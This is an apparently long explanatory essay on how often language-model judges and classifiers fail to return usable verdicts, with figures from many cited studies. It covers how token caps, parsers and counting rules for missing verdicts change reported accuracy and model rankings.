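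A related experiment in the same study kept the 1,536-token cap and lost 36% to 50% of its replies. A later version, with a cap of 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, lost 1.8% to 5.4%.

O'Hare capped the judge that scored these answers at only 200 tokens. The judge was GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers. If O'Hare had used Qwen3.8-27B with the same cap, most of the scores would probably have been missing.

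### When a larger cap helps

Raising the cap from b to c recovers the replies whose natural length L falls between the two, a share of P(b < L ≤ c). This share is large when most of the truncated replies were close to finishing, and small when most would have run far past c.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, recovered many answers by raising the token cap, again with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. On a sample of 512 questions with reasoning off, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Raising it to 4,096 on all 1,319 questions corrected no answers and made one right answer wrong. The average reply grew only from 290 to 293 tokens. In a separate run with reasoning on and a cap of 256, every reply ran out of tokens before the answer began.

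A reply's natural length depends on more than the model. With reasoning off and a cap of 256 tokens, 88.8% of Qwen3-8B's replies finished in the test by Nie and colleagues, but only 40.8% did in Verma's, which presumably used different prompts.

A larger cap helped much less in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested a reasoning model on multiple-choice questions about accounting and auditing law from Taiwan's national examinations. Doubling the cap from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens reduced the share of unreadable replies only from 15.9% to 14.0%. Accuracy rose by 0.21 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.6, and the run took 1.72 times as long.

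| Test | Change in cap | Truncated, empty or unreadable before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: GSM8K, reasoning on | 256 to 512 | 98.6% | 62.6% |
| Verma: GSM8K, reasoning off | 256 to 1,024 | 59.2% | 0.2% |
| O'Hare: questions with and without extracts | 1,536 to 4,096 | 17.9% | 1.3% |
| Huang and colleagues: accounting and auditing law | 8,192 to 16,384 | 15.9% | 14.0% |

In the law test, the larger cap recovered 130 questions but lost 103 others that had readable answers before, a small net gain of 27. A larger cap cannot cut off a reply that would have finished under the smaller one, so the losses must come from other differences between the two runs. Most likely the model reasoned differently the second time and sometimes went on for longer. Some of the 130 recoveries probably also came from this variation, and a second run at the old cap might have produced them too.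 Verma largely avoided this problem by having the model choose its most probable token at every step, so the longer run mostly repeated the shorter one and then continued.

Huang and colleagues also found that in most replies that reached the cap, the model went back and forth between different readings of a statute without reaching an answer. Only 8% repeated the same text in a loop.

The shop's auditor could get stuck in the same way. "Your $40 will be back on your card by Friday" might be a promise, or it might describe a refund that staff have already approved. If the shop's rule doesn't cover refunds that are already approved, a model could generate arguments for both readings until it reached the token cap, however high it was set. Raising the cap would then increase the shop's bill without producing a verdict.

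The stop reason and the token count look the same whether a model needed a few more tokens or could not settle on an answer. An evaluator can tell the difference by reading the reasoning, where the provider shows it, or by running a small sample at several token caps. In the GSM8K tests by Nie and colleagues, samples of 50 questions predicted accuracy across a range of caps with a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the truncation rate hardly falls from one cap to the next, raising the cap further is unlikely to help much.

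The questions a model cannot settle may also cluster by subject. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B gave a readable answer to 94.3% of the questions across all 148 subjects in the Taiwanese examinations, but to only 64–75% in a group of law subjects where it scored worst. That group includes accounting and auditing law, where 86% of replies were readable at the same cap in the doubling test, so the two runs presumably differed in some other setting. Checking a message against a written rule is more like answering a law question than doing grade-school arithmetic, so a larger cap may recover fewer of an auditor's missing verdicts than the GSM8K results suggest.

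## How often do current models fail to give a usable verdict, and is it reported?

Studies of language models as judges and classifiers have found missing-verdict rates from almost zero to more than a third. The strongest current models are mostly near the low end, but a model's rate can vary widely between tasks.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 judges on the same 5,172 questions. Four other studies each used a single task. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' Python programs. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six models score other models' plans for using software tools. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026) asked five small models which Linux packages are relevant to cryptography. *Agreeing on the Answer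 but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to classify the mistakes in mathematics solutions.

This table combines their rates with some from the earlier studies:

| Study | Task | Judges | Attempts | Answer format and any known token cap | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking Inertia* | Label models' outputs | One | 572,688 | One label | 0.01% |
| Li and colleagues | Compare answers, check facts, grade answers | 14 language models | 5,172 each | JSON with a verdict and probabilities; 8,192 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 256 for two local models | 0.4% overall, 0% to 3.4% by judge |
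| Hirsch and colleagues | Is a package relevant to cryptography? | Five small models | 65,294 each | JSON with true or false | 0.11% to 1.74% |
| Yu and colleagues | How much responsibility or blame? | 32 models | 7,639 questions | One of four labels | 1.5% overall |
| Beesetty | Classify mistakes in mathematics | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,376 | JSON with quoted evidence | 1.8% |
| Verma and colleagues | Score plans for using tools | Six models | 321,648 | JSON with four scores | 3.3% |
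| Soccio and colleagues | Benign or malignant? | GPT-5 | 300 per prompt | Free text, read by hand | 4.3% and 9.0% |
| Jain and colleagues | Is the feedback valid? | 14 models | About 193,000 | JSON that repeats the feedback | 9.7% |
| Usami and colleagues | Compare two answers | Devstral Small 2 | 612 | JSON with no text around it | 34.5% |

These rates measure slightly different things. Verma and colleagues counted only verdicts still missing after two retries. Hirsch and colleagues' parser fixed common faults, such as missing quotation marks, before it rejected a reply. Li and colleagues fixed nothing, and they rejected some replies with a readable verdict because the numbers beside it broke their rules.

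### Fifteen judges on the same questions

One of the fifteen judges, JEV, is a purpose-built classifier from the company TypeSafe. It takes written instructions but returns a probability for each permitted label and never writes any text. Li and colleagues told the other fourteen, all ordinary language models, to return a JSON object with a verdict and a probability for every label. The questions covered 1,850 pairs of answers to compare, 3,000 answers to check against evidence, 150 replies to grade against a reference answer, and 172 easy controls.

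A reply was valid only if it had every field, a permitted label and probabilities that added up to 1, give or take 0.025. The verdict also had to be the label with the highest probability. If a judge answered "A" but gave A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6, the reply was invalid. The software did not retry invalid replies, though it made up to three attempts when a connection failed.

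JEV and five of the language models gave a valid verdict every time. The five were GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemini 3 Flash. The remaining nine judges missed 279 verdicts in total, and two of them, Qwen3.6 27B and GPT-OSS 120B, were responsible for 252. This table leaves out Qwen3 32B, which missed one:

| Judge | Missing verdicts | Provider failed | Reply broke the rules | Connection failed | JudgeBench accuracy, all attempts | JudgeBench accuracy, valid only |
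|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 90.9% | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 88.9% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 13 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 74.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78 | 77 | 0 | 1 | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 174 | 24 | 117 | 33 | 72.3% | 87.5% |

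JudgeBench is a set of 350 difficult pairs of answers on subjects such as logic, mathematics and code. Li and colleagues use attempted-item accuracy as their main score and give valid-only accuracy in an appendix. The two are almost the same for most judges, but they differ by 15.2 percentage points for Qwen3.6. Dividing its attempted-item accuracy by its valid-only accuracy gives a validity rate of 82.6%, so Qwen3.6 gave no usable verdict on about 61 of the 350 pairs. The same calculation gives about 6% missing on RewardBench, an easier set of pairs, and less than 1% on the fact-checking questions. Qwen3.6's overall validity rate is 96.6%, which does not show how much more often it failed on the hardest questions.

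Qwen3.6 ranks eleventh of the fifteen models on JudgeBench by attempted-item accuracy and sixth by valid-only accuracy. The sixth-place rank may be too high, because the pairs without a verdict may have been harder than the rest.

Fourteen of the fifteen judges had perfect scores on the controls. The other, Qwen3.6, scored 105 out of 108 and 61 out of 64 only because six of its verdicts were missing. Someone who saw only those scores might think it had misjudged six easy questions.

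The losses increase when a test needs more than one verdict for each item. Li and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. Checking for this bias requires a valid verdict in each order, and Qwen3.6 gave valid verdicts in both orders for only 263 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs.

GPT-4.1 mini never failed to give a verdict, as was true of some other judges, but it was the least accurate judge on JudgeBench, getting 64.0% of the pairs right. JEV got 78.6% right, and GPT-6 Astra got 93.1%.

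### Do only small models fail?

Very small models can fail often, as the one-billion-parameter model in the 5G study did. Jain and colleagues also suggest that larger models are more reliable. They found fewer missing labels from Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4.1, which they call relatively large, than from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo, which they call smaller. But this is weak evidence about size, because their developers do not publish the models' sizes and GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's flagship when it came out.

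The package study has known sizes and a true yes-or-no question. Hirsch and colleagues gave each model the name, description and dependencies of 65,294 packages from Fedora, a version of Linux, and asked whether each package was relevant to cryptography:

| Model | File size | Missing verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 2.1 GB | 72 | 0.11% |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | 3.9 GB | 320 | 0.49% |
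| Llama 3 8B | 4.4 GB | 200 | 0.31% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.2 GB | 95 | 0.15% |
| GPT4All 13B Snoozy | 6.9 GB | 1,137 | 1.74% |

The smallest of the five models failed least often and the largest most often, but among the three in between, larger models failed less. The largest is also the oldest, from 2023, and many of its failures came from consistent formatting mistakes that a better parser could have corrected. Hirsch and colleagues chose models that an organisation can run on its own computers, so their results do not show whether size matters among much larger models.

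They also dropped any package on which even one model failed. This removed 1,765 packages (2.70%), more than the worst model failed on by itself.

*AgentJudgeBench* covers a wider range of model sizes. The models under test had to return a plan as a list of tool calls in JSON, which is harder than giving a verdict. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, produced no usable plan for about 15.6% of inputs, compared with only 0.1% for GPT-5.4. Stronger models were more reliable overall, but larger models were not always more reliable than smaller ones. Qwen3-32B failed on about 10.4% of inputs, compared with about 3.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

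How often a judge fails also depends on which model's output it is judging. In Beesetty's study, twelve models each attempted 198 mathematics problems, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the solutions. Beesetty excluded 60 of the 2,376 records. In 43 of them the judge returned the JSON without filling it in, and the other 17 contained an error message from the solving or judging step. Qwen2.5-32B accounted for 28 of the excluded records, Neural-Chat-7B for 13 and Yi-34B for 10, while five models had none.

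The judge stayed the same throughout, so its size cannot explain these differences. The size of the model that wrote the solution does not explain them either, since two of the three models with the most exclusions have more than 30 billion parameters, while both 14-billion-parameter models kept all their records. The exclusions affect comparisons between the twelve models, because Qwen2.5-32B's results cover 170 problems and some others cover all 198.

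### Do the strongest models still fail?

OpenAI's recent models rarely fail to return a verdict. In the fifteen-judge comparison, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra failed to return four of their 15,516 verdicts, all because of connection errors. In follow-up tests with 9,100 judgements, GPT-6 Astra failed to return three more because OpenAI's content filter rejected the prompts under a biology policy.

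Claude Sonnet 5 broke the format rules in eight of 5,172 replies (0.15%), even though the request included a JSON schema, which describes the fields a reply must contain. Some of these failures may have occurred because a schema can require a number for each label but can't make the numbers add up to 1. In Beesetty's study, the same model left the JSON unfilled in 1.8% of cases, about twelve times as often. That task required it to read a full solution in one of eleven languages and quote evidence for several kinds of mistake.

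The largest failures by capable models seem to come from their configuration. Three of the judges that Li and colleagues tested are Qwen models with 27 billion parameters:

| Model | Where it ran | Reasoning | Format control | Missing verdicts | JudgeBench accuracy, valid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | The researchers' own hardware | Off | Constrained JSON | 0 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Groq | Low | JSON schema | 13 | 76.2% |
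| Qwen3.6 27B | Groq | Default | JSON without a schema | 174 | 87.5% |

Groq, which runs open models for customers, limited the Qwen models to 32,000 output tokens a minute, and some of Qwen3.6's requests failed as a result. No schema forced Qwen3.6 to include the right fields, and 117 of its replies broke the rules. The three models differ in too many ways to tell which setting caused the most failures. Qwen3.6 was by far the most accurate of the three when it gave a verdict. If this was due to longer reasoning, the same setting may have both improved its judgement and used up its token allowance.

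GPT-OSS 120B also ran on Groq with a schema, and 77 of its 78 missing verdicts came from errors in Groq's structured-output system. Software that enforces a format can therefore also cause missing verdicts.

One badly chosen setting can make a capable model appear to fail. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models. One of them, RedSage-Bench, stops generation as soon as the model starts a new line. This works for a model that writes its answer on the first line, but Qwen3.6-35B starts a new line while it is still reasoning, so its replies came back empty. When the researchers removed the stopping rule, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, and stripped out the reasoning before looking for the answer, the model's score rose by 85.9 percentage points. None of the other nine models had this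 problem, so testing the settings on one of them would not have revealed it.

In *AgentJudgeBench*, the missing verdicts were mostly for the longest plans, written by GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. These plans brought the prompt close to the text limit of some judges' services, particularly Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and the judges returned truncated replies or broken JSON. Verma and colleagues stopped after two retries because retries recovered fewer than 5% of the verdicts that kept failing.

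The 14 judges in *Beyond Consensus* lost far more verdicts, mostly because of the answer format. Each judge had to repeat a piece of feedback and its line number before labelling it "valid" or "invalid". If the judge paraphrased the feedback or gave a range of lines, the software could not match the label to the original. Jain and colleagues then accepted close matches and synonyms such as "incorrect", which recovered nearly two-thirds of the missing labels and cut their share from 9.7% to 3.5%. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the 9.7% is also a poor guide to current ones.

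The missing labels greatly affected the study's estimates of how much of each model's feedback was valid. Initially, the researchers accepted a piece of feedback if at least eight of the 14 judges called it valid, so a missing label counted as a vote against it. The largest error in these estimates fell from 14.8% to 4.8% after the repairs.

### Where papers report missing verdicts

It is harder to establish whether papers underreport missing verdicts. A paper that never mentions them cannot supply a rate, so the studies above are probably more careful than average. Measuring underreporting would require a random sample of papers that use language models as judges, and a count of how many say what happened to unusable replies. The six papers below all mention missing verdicts, but not equally prominently:

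| Study | Where the information appears | Treatment of missing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Main results table, with causes in an appendix | Scored as wrong |
| Hirsch and colleagues | A table in the main text | Package dropped for all five models |
| Beesetty | Main text, with the number of records left for each model | Dropped |
| Jain and colleagues | Main text, with counts by judge in an appendix | Repaired where possible |
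| Yu and colleagues | Main text states the exclusion, with details in an appendix | Dropped |
| Verma and colleagues | An appendix | Dropped after two retries |

Berriche and colleagues give indirect evidence that reporting is patchy. For each of the eight benchmarks, they compared the published description with the released code and noted any setting that neither specified. One setting they tracked was the "denominator policy", meaning which questions count towards the total when the software calculates a score. They found what they call denominator inflation in three benchmarks, with a gap of up to 99.8 percentage points between scores. They recommend that evaluations report invalid responses as standard practice, which suggests that many do not. But the eight benchmarks all come from one field, so they don't establish how common the omission is elsewhere.

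Even when a study reports its validity rate, it may have lost more data than that rate suggests. Yu and colleagues also score whether a model ranks the people in a story by blame as humans do, and one invalid answer excludes the whole story from this score. With three people in a story and 98.49% of answers valid, this would exclude about 4.5% of stories if the failures were independent.

The overall figure also does not show which items are missing. Verma and colleagues saw no reason to expect bias from excluding the missing verdicts, because these were spread evenly across difficulty levels and plan types. But they report that the missing verdicts were concentrated on the longest plans written by two of the five plan-writing models. Their scores are therefore weaker evidence of how judges handle long plans, which are probably among the hardest to check.

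*AgentJudgeBench* reports in its appendix that roughly 10,500 evaluations never produced a verdict, but someone who read only the main text might not realise that any were missing. The main text describes 321,648 "completed evaluations", which is exactly 53,608 plans multiplied by six judges, so the total seems to include the evaluations without a verdict.

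## How do missing verdicts change accuracy and rankings?

When a model returns no usable verdict for an item, nobody knows whether its verdict would have been right. Any single accuracy figure therefore depends on an assumption about the missing verdicts. If many are missing, the choice of assumption can change which model ranks first.

### The range of possible scores

Let v be the validity rate and a the valid-only accuracy, so that attempted-item accuracy is v × a. Now suppose the model had answered every item. It would keep the share it already got right, v × a, and could have got anywhere from none to all of the missing items right. Those items make up a share of 1 − v, so:

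v × a ≤ accuracy if the model had answered every item ≤ v × a + (1 − v)

The range is 1 − v wide, where v is the validity rate, so it spans one percentage point at 99% validity and 30 points at 70%. Unlike ordinary sampling error, it does not shrink as the test gets longer.

Suppose the shop tries two models as auditors on the same 1,000 replies, of which 200 are violations and 800 are clean. Model A returns a verdict for every reply. It catches 160 violations and passes 720 clean replies. Model B returns only 700 verdicts. It catches 90 of the 100 violations it judges and passes 570 of the 600 clean replies it judges. The other 100 violations and 200 clean replies have no verdict.

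| Model and counting rule | Correct | Counted | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no verdicts missing | 880 | 1,000 | 88.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| B, missing verdicts dropped | 660 | 700 | 94.3% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| B, missing verdicts wrong | 660 | 1,000 | 66.0% | 45.0% | 28.1% |
| B, missing verdicts mean "clean" | 860 | 1,000 | 86.0% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| B, missing verdicts mean "violation" | 760 | 1,000 | 76.0% | 95.0% | 45.2% |

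(In the third row, each missing violation counts as missed and each missing clean reply counts as flagged.)

Model B has higher accuracy than Model A if the shop drops the missing verdicts, but lower accuracy under the other three rules. B has higher recall only if the shop drops the missing verdicts or treats them as violations. If B had given a readable verdict every time, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 66.0% to 96.0%. Model A's 88.0% falls inside that range, so the test does not show which model is more accurate.

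It does show what B would need. To match A's 880 correct verdicts, B would have to get 220 of the 300 missing replies right, or 73.3%. The general formula is:

accuracy needed on the missing items = (A's accuracy − v × a) / (1 − v)

B was right on 94.3% of the replies it answered, so it could do much worse on the 300 it didn't answer and still come out ahead. If model A did badly on those 300, they are probably harder than average. The shop can also compare the two models on the 700 replies that both answered, but A's overall score isn't enough for that, because A could have got anywhere from 580 to 700 of them right.

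When few verdicts are missing, the range of possible scores is too narrow to matter. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models against current Australian clinical policy and leaves unreadable replies out of its scores. On one set of questions, two Claude models gave three such replies between them. Scoring these as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5 from 82.2% to about 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 74.3% to about 73.7%. Scoring them as right would raise the two models to about 82.5% and 74.5%. Fable 5 stays well ahead in every case.

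A model with many missing verdicts can still be ranked clearly above or below some rivals. In the comparison of fifteen judges by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.6 27B had a validity rate of 82.6% on JudgeBench and got 72.3% of all the pairs right. If all its missing verdicts had been correct, it would have scored 89.7%, still below GPT-6 Astra's 93.1%. But JEV's 78.6% falls between Qwen3.6's 72.3% and 89.7%, so the order of those two is uncertain.

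### Which verdicts go missing

The two limits require no assumptions about the missing items. Narrowing the range between them requires some knowledge of why the verdicts are missing, and statisticians distinguish three situations.

In the simplest case, verdicts are lost at random, which is called "missing completely at random". For example, the shop's connection might drop now and then, regardless of which message the auditor is checking. The remaining verdicts are then a fair sample of all of them, so valid-only accuracy is a good estimate of the accuracy the auditor would have had without the losses.

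Sometimes the losses depend on something the shop can see, such as message length. Suppose half of 1,000 messages are short and half are long. The auditor answers all 500 short ones and gets 95% right, but it answers only 200 of the long ones and gets 80% of those right. Valid-only accuracy is 635 out of 700, or 90.7%, which gives the short messages too much weight. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%. This correction works if the losses are random among messages of the same length. Statisticians call such losses "missing at random", even though they depend on length.

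The third situation, called "missing not at random", is the hardest to correct. Whether a verdict is missing depends on what it would have been, even after the shop has accounted for everything it can see. For example, an auditor might fail to give verdicts on exactly the messages it would have misjudged. The remaining verdicts don't show this pattern, so reweighting them can't remove the error. The shop can report the full range of possible values or get the missing verdicts some other way.

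A validity rate for the whole test can hide losses from a single class. Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, asked GPT-4o to sort 5,072 answers from a German survey into 22 categories. The survey question was why people took part. One category, "no reason", covered replies such as "don't know" and "???". With a prompt that only listed the categories, the results were:

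| Answers, as classed by human experts | Total | No usable category | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No reason" | 359 | 219 | 39.0% |
| All other categories | 4,713 | 1 | 99.98% |
| All answers | 5,072 | 220 | 95.7% |

Von der Heyde and colleagues explain that the models often treated "no reason" answers as if there were no answer to classify. GPT-4o correctly labelled 134 of these answers, which is 95.7% of those it classified and 37.3% of all of them. The researchers kept the missing outputs in their scoring because dropping them would have inflated the score of a category that the model mostly failed to classify.

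A researcher who checked only the category totals would not have noticed that most of the real "no reason" answers were missing. GPT-4o also put 270 answers about incentives, such as the five euros that came with each invitation, under "no reason". This brought its total for the category to 417, more than the true 359.

The pattern is at least visible in this survey, because a reader who sees "???" can predict the failure. These answers are also not hard for a person to classify.

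### Silence counted as "benign"

Many detection systems treat a missing verdict as "nothing found". *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) did so when testing seven open models on detecting money laundering. The models judged 3,753 synthetic bank transfers, 1,251 of them illicit. For each transfer, the prompt described the surrounding accounts and payments. One version of the prompt also included twelve worked examples, which added about 30,000 tokens.

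In one run with the longer prompt, Qwen3.5-27B returned nothing for 1,453 transfers (38.7%). For 1,443 of these, the server rejected the request before the model processed it, because the prompt and the space reserved for the reply exceeded the context limit. In the example the researchers print, the request was 131,073 tokens, one over the limit. The model can handle about twice as many tokens, but the researchers had set a lower limit to save memory.

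Their published counts for this run imply roughly the following results:

| | Flagged | Passed | No response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 690 | 11 | 550 | 1,251 |
| Benign | 1,453 | 146 | 903 | 2,502 |

Qwen3.5-27B's recall is 55% if missing responses are counted as "benign", but 98% among the illicit transfers it responded to. It flagged almost every transfer it responded to, including about 91% of the benign ones, yet it had the fewest flags of the seven models and could have been mistaken for the most cautious.

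Nitarach and colleagues do not report plain accuracy, but their counts are detailed enough to work it out under three counting rules:

| Model | No response | Accuracy, missing means "benign" | Accuracy, missing dropped | Accuracy, missing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.7% | 46.3% | 36.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.0% | 41.3% | 37.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.9% | 40.6% | 40.5% | 40.1% |
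| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.0% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.4% | 37.2% | 35.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.9% | 36.2% | 36.0% | 35.7% |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 2.0% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 33.8% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first, fourth or last depending on the rule for scoring missing verdicts. It ranks first on accuracy under the "benign" rule because two-thirds of the transfers were benign, so counting a missing verdict as benign was correct more often than the model's own verdicts were. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 66.7%. The same rule puts the model last on F1, which combines precision and recall and is one of the measures the researchers report.

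These scores are weak evidence of how well the models detect money laundering, because the prompts did not mark which transfer the model had to judge, and 324 of them did not include that transfer. These flaws do not change the effect of the counting rule.

The cause of the losses was known here too. The server rejected every request over a length limit. Weighting by length would not have helped, because there were no verdicts on the longest prompts to give extra weight to. About 44% of the illicit transfers got no response, compared with 36% of the benign ones, presumably because the illicit ones tended to have longer descriptions.

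### Rankings under seven token caps

Verdicts are more likely to be missing for hard items. These items take more reasoning, so the model is more likely to reach its token cap before giving a verdict. They often come with long documents, which can exceed a context limit. The model may also hedge on an unclear case and never give a label. If verdicts for hard items are missing, valid-only accuracy is measured on an easier set of items than the full test.

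The most detailed study of how missing answers affect rankings is *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, by Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026). They gave four open models the 1,319 GSM8K problems, 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each model attempted every question under seven token caps (64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096), for a total of 56,476 attempts. The tasks call for a number or a letter from A to D rather than a yes-or-no verdict, but a truncated reply counts as wrong in the same way.

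This table shows the leading model at each of four caps. An asterisk marks a lead over the second-place model that was not statistically significant.

| Test | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2%* | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama 3.3 70B, 49.4% | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8%* |
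| GPQA-Diamond | Llama 3.1 8B, 7.1%* | Llama 3.1 8B, 21.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0%* |

The leader changes on all three tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest model leads at the 512-token cap with 21.2%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. The ranking at that cap mostly reflects which models finish within it.

Even with the largest cap of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3 32B, which reasons before it answers, ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B.

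Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore scored the models on three sets of questions:

- All the questions, with truncated replies counted as wrong. This is attempted-item accuracy.
- For each model, only the questions that it finished. This is close to valid-only accuracy. As the researchers point out, it is biased upwards, because a model tends to finish the questions that it finds easier.
- Only the questions that all four models finished. Every model then faces the same test, but the set can be small, and it still leaves out whatever the slowest model found hard.

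Some of the rankings stayed the same on the questions that all four models finished. At 4,096 tokens on GSM8K, there were 1,264 such questions, and GPT-OSS 20B led Qwen3 32B on them by 95.9% to 93.2%. On GPQA-Diamond there were only 71, and GPT-OSS 20B led again, by 85.9% to 64.8%. Qwen3 32B was second on those 71 questions, but on all 198, Llama 3.3 70B was second with 50.0%, and Qwen3 32B scored at most about 28% because it left so many unfinished.

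On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B had the highest accuracy across all questions, at about 71%, but Qwen3 32B led with 86.7% on the questions that every model finished. Qwen3 ranked lower on the full test because it left some replies unfinished. The paper treats both rankings as legitimate, since one measures whether a model can answer within the token cap and the other whether it can answer given enough tokens.

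On GPQA-Diamond, the questions that Qwen3 32B failed to finish were also much harder for GPT-OSS 20B. GPT-OSS got 61 of the 71 shared questions right (85.9%) and 101 of all 198. It therefore got only 40 of the other 127 right (31.5%), and Qwen3 had left nearly all of those unfinished. Qwen3's accuracy on the questions it finished is a poor guide to how it would have done on the rest.

Some of the small leads may be noise. In 1,193 cases, which the researchers describe as overthinking, a model answered correctly under one cap and wrongly under a larger one, although it finished both times. As in the Taiwanese law test, differences between runs are a more likely explanation, especially for Llama 3.1 8B, which ran on three hosting services. GPT-OSS 20B's lead on GPQA-Diamond at 4,096 tokens was only two questions, and a repeat could easily reverse it.

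A parser can affect rankings as much as a token cap. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four subjects. Replacing the parser raised Llama 3.3 70B's scores by up to 206%, and with the new parser it scored highest of the five on prompts without worked examples. The two parsers printed in the paper differ only slightly, mainly in how they read "Science/Technology", which seems too little to explain the gain. Dwivedi and Soni also calculated scores on the readable verdicts alone, but used them only for diagnosis because the failures might not have been spread evenly across the subjects.

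### When the counting rule makes little difference

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) found much smaller effects in a study of 52,500 judgements. Seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, were asked whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. Each model gave ten replies for every combination of 250 items and three prompts. One prompt withheld the reference, so the model had to solve the problem itself. Overall, 94.2% of the replies had a readable verdict.

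They then recalculated each model's total error rate in three ways, by counting the missing verdicts as "agrees", counting them as "disagrees", and dropping them. The choice changed the rate by at most 0.061, and by less than 0.02 for five of the seven models.

One reason is that most of the models had few missing verdicts. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, gave no readable verdict in 23% of its replies and accounted for more than half of all failures.

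The size of a change also depends on the measure. The total error rate adds the share of wrong answers a model accepts to the share of right answers it rejects, so it runs from 0 to 2. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a change of 0.061 in this rate equals about 3 percentage points of accuracy.

Counting every missing verdict as "agrees" also creates errors on the wrong answers and correct verdicts on the right ones, and these partly cancel out. Let E be the total error rate among the readable verdicts, and suppose that the same share m is missing from both classes. Then:

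- counting the missing verdicts as either class changes the total error rate by m × (1 − E)
- counting them all as wrong raises it by m × (2 − E)

With the first prompt, on a set of items split almost evenly between right and wrong answers, Gemma 3 1B had a total error rate of 0.908, compared with 1 for tossing a coin. If 23% of its verdicts were missing from each class, counting them as "agrees" or "disagrees" would change the rate by only about 0.02. Counting them as wrong, which Zhang and Martinez did not try, would raise it by about 0.25 and lower accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. The model would accept about 84% of wrong answers if missing verdicts counted as "agrees" and 61% if they counted as "disagrees".

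Their result therefore shows that the total error rate barely depends on which class receives the missing verdicts, not that missing verdicts do little harm. The cancelling also depends on verdicts being missing for similar shares of both classes. In the shop's test, Model B's verdicts were missing for half of the violations and a quarter of the clean replies. Its total error rate is 0.15 if the shop drops the missing verdicts, 0.34 if it counts them as "violation" and 0.59 if it counts them as "clean".

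The losses grew when the researchers fitted statistical models to the repeated replies, because they left out any item with fewer than three readable replies out of ten. This removed only 204 of 5,250 combinations across all models and prompts. But 119 of those came from Gemma 3 1B with a single prompt, which also asked for a difficulty rating, and they made up nearly half of its 250 items. The failures must have clustered on particular items, because spreading them randomly would have removed fewer than 40% of the items, even if all of the model's unreadable replies had come from this prompt. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation sway yes-or-no judgements, had a similar loss. One of its analyses required at least five readable replies out of ten and covered 7,079 of 8,387 observations.

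Unreadable replies may distort comparisons between prompts for the same model less than comparisons between models. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested models on sorting documents into sixteen types. Mistral 7B gave an unreadable reply for 2,771 of 38,377 documents, and gpt-oss-20b did so for 9. The study first scored these replies as errors, then repeated every comparison without the affected documents. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by about three percentage points on each of its three prompts, but their order stayed the same, and no comparison changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance. If two models were close in accuracy, a three-point rise for one and almost none for the other could still reverse their ranking.

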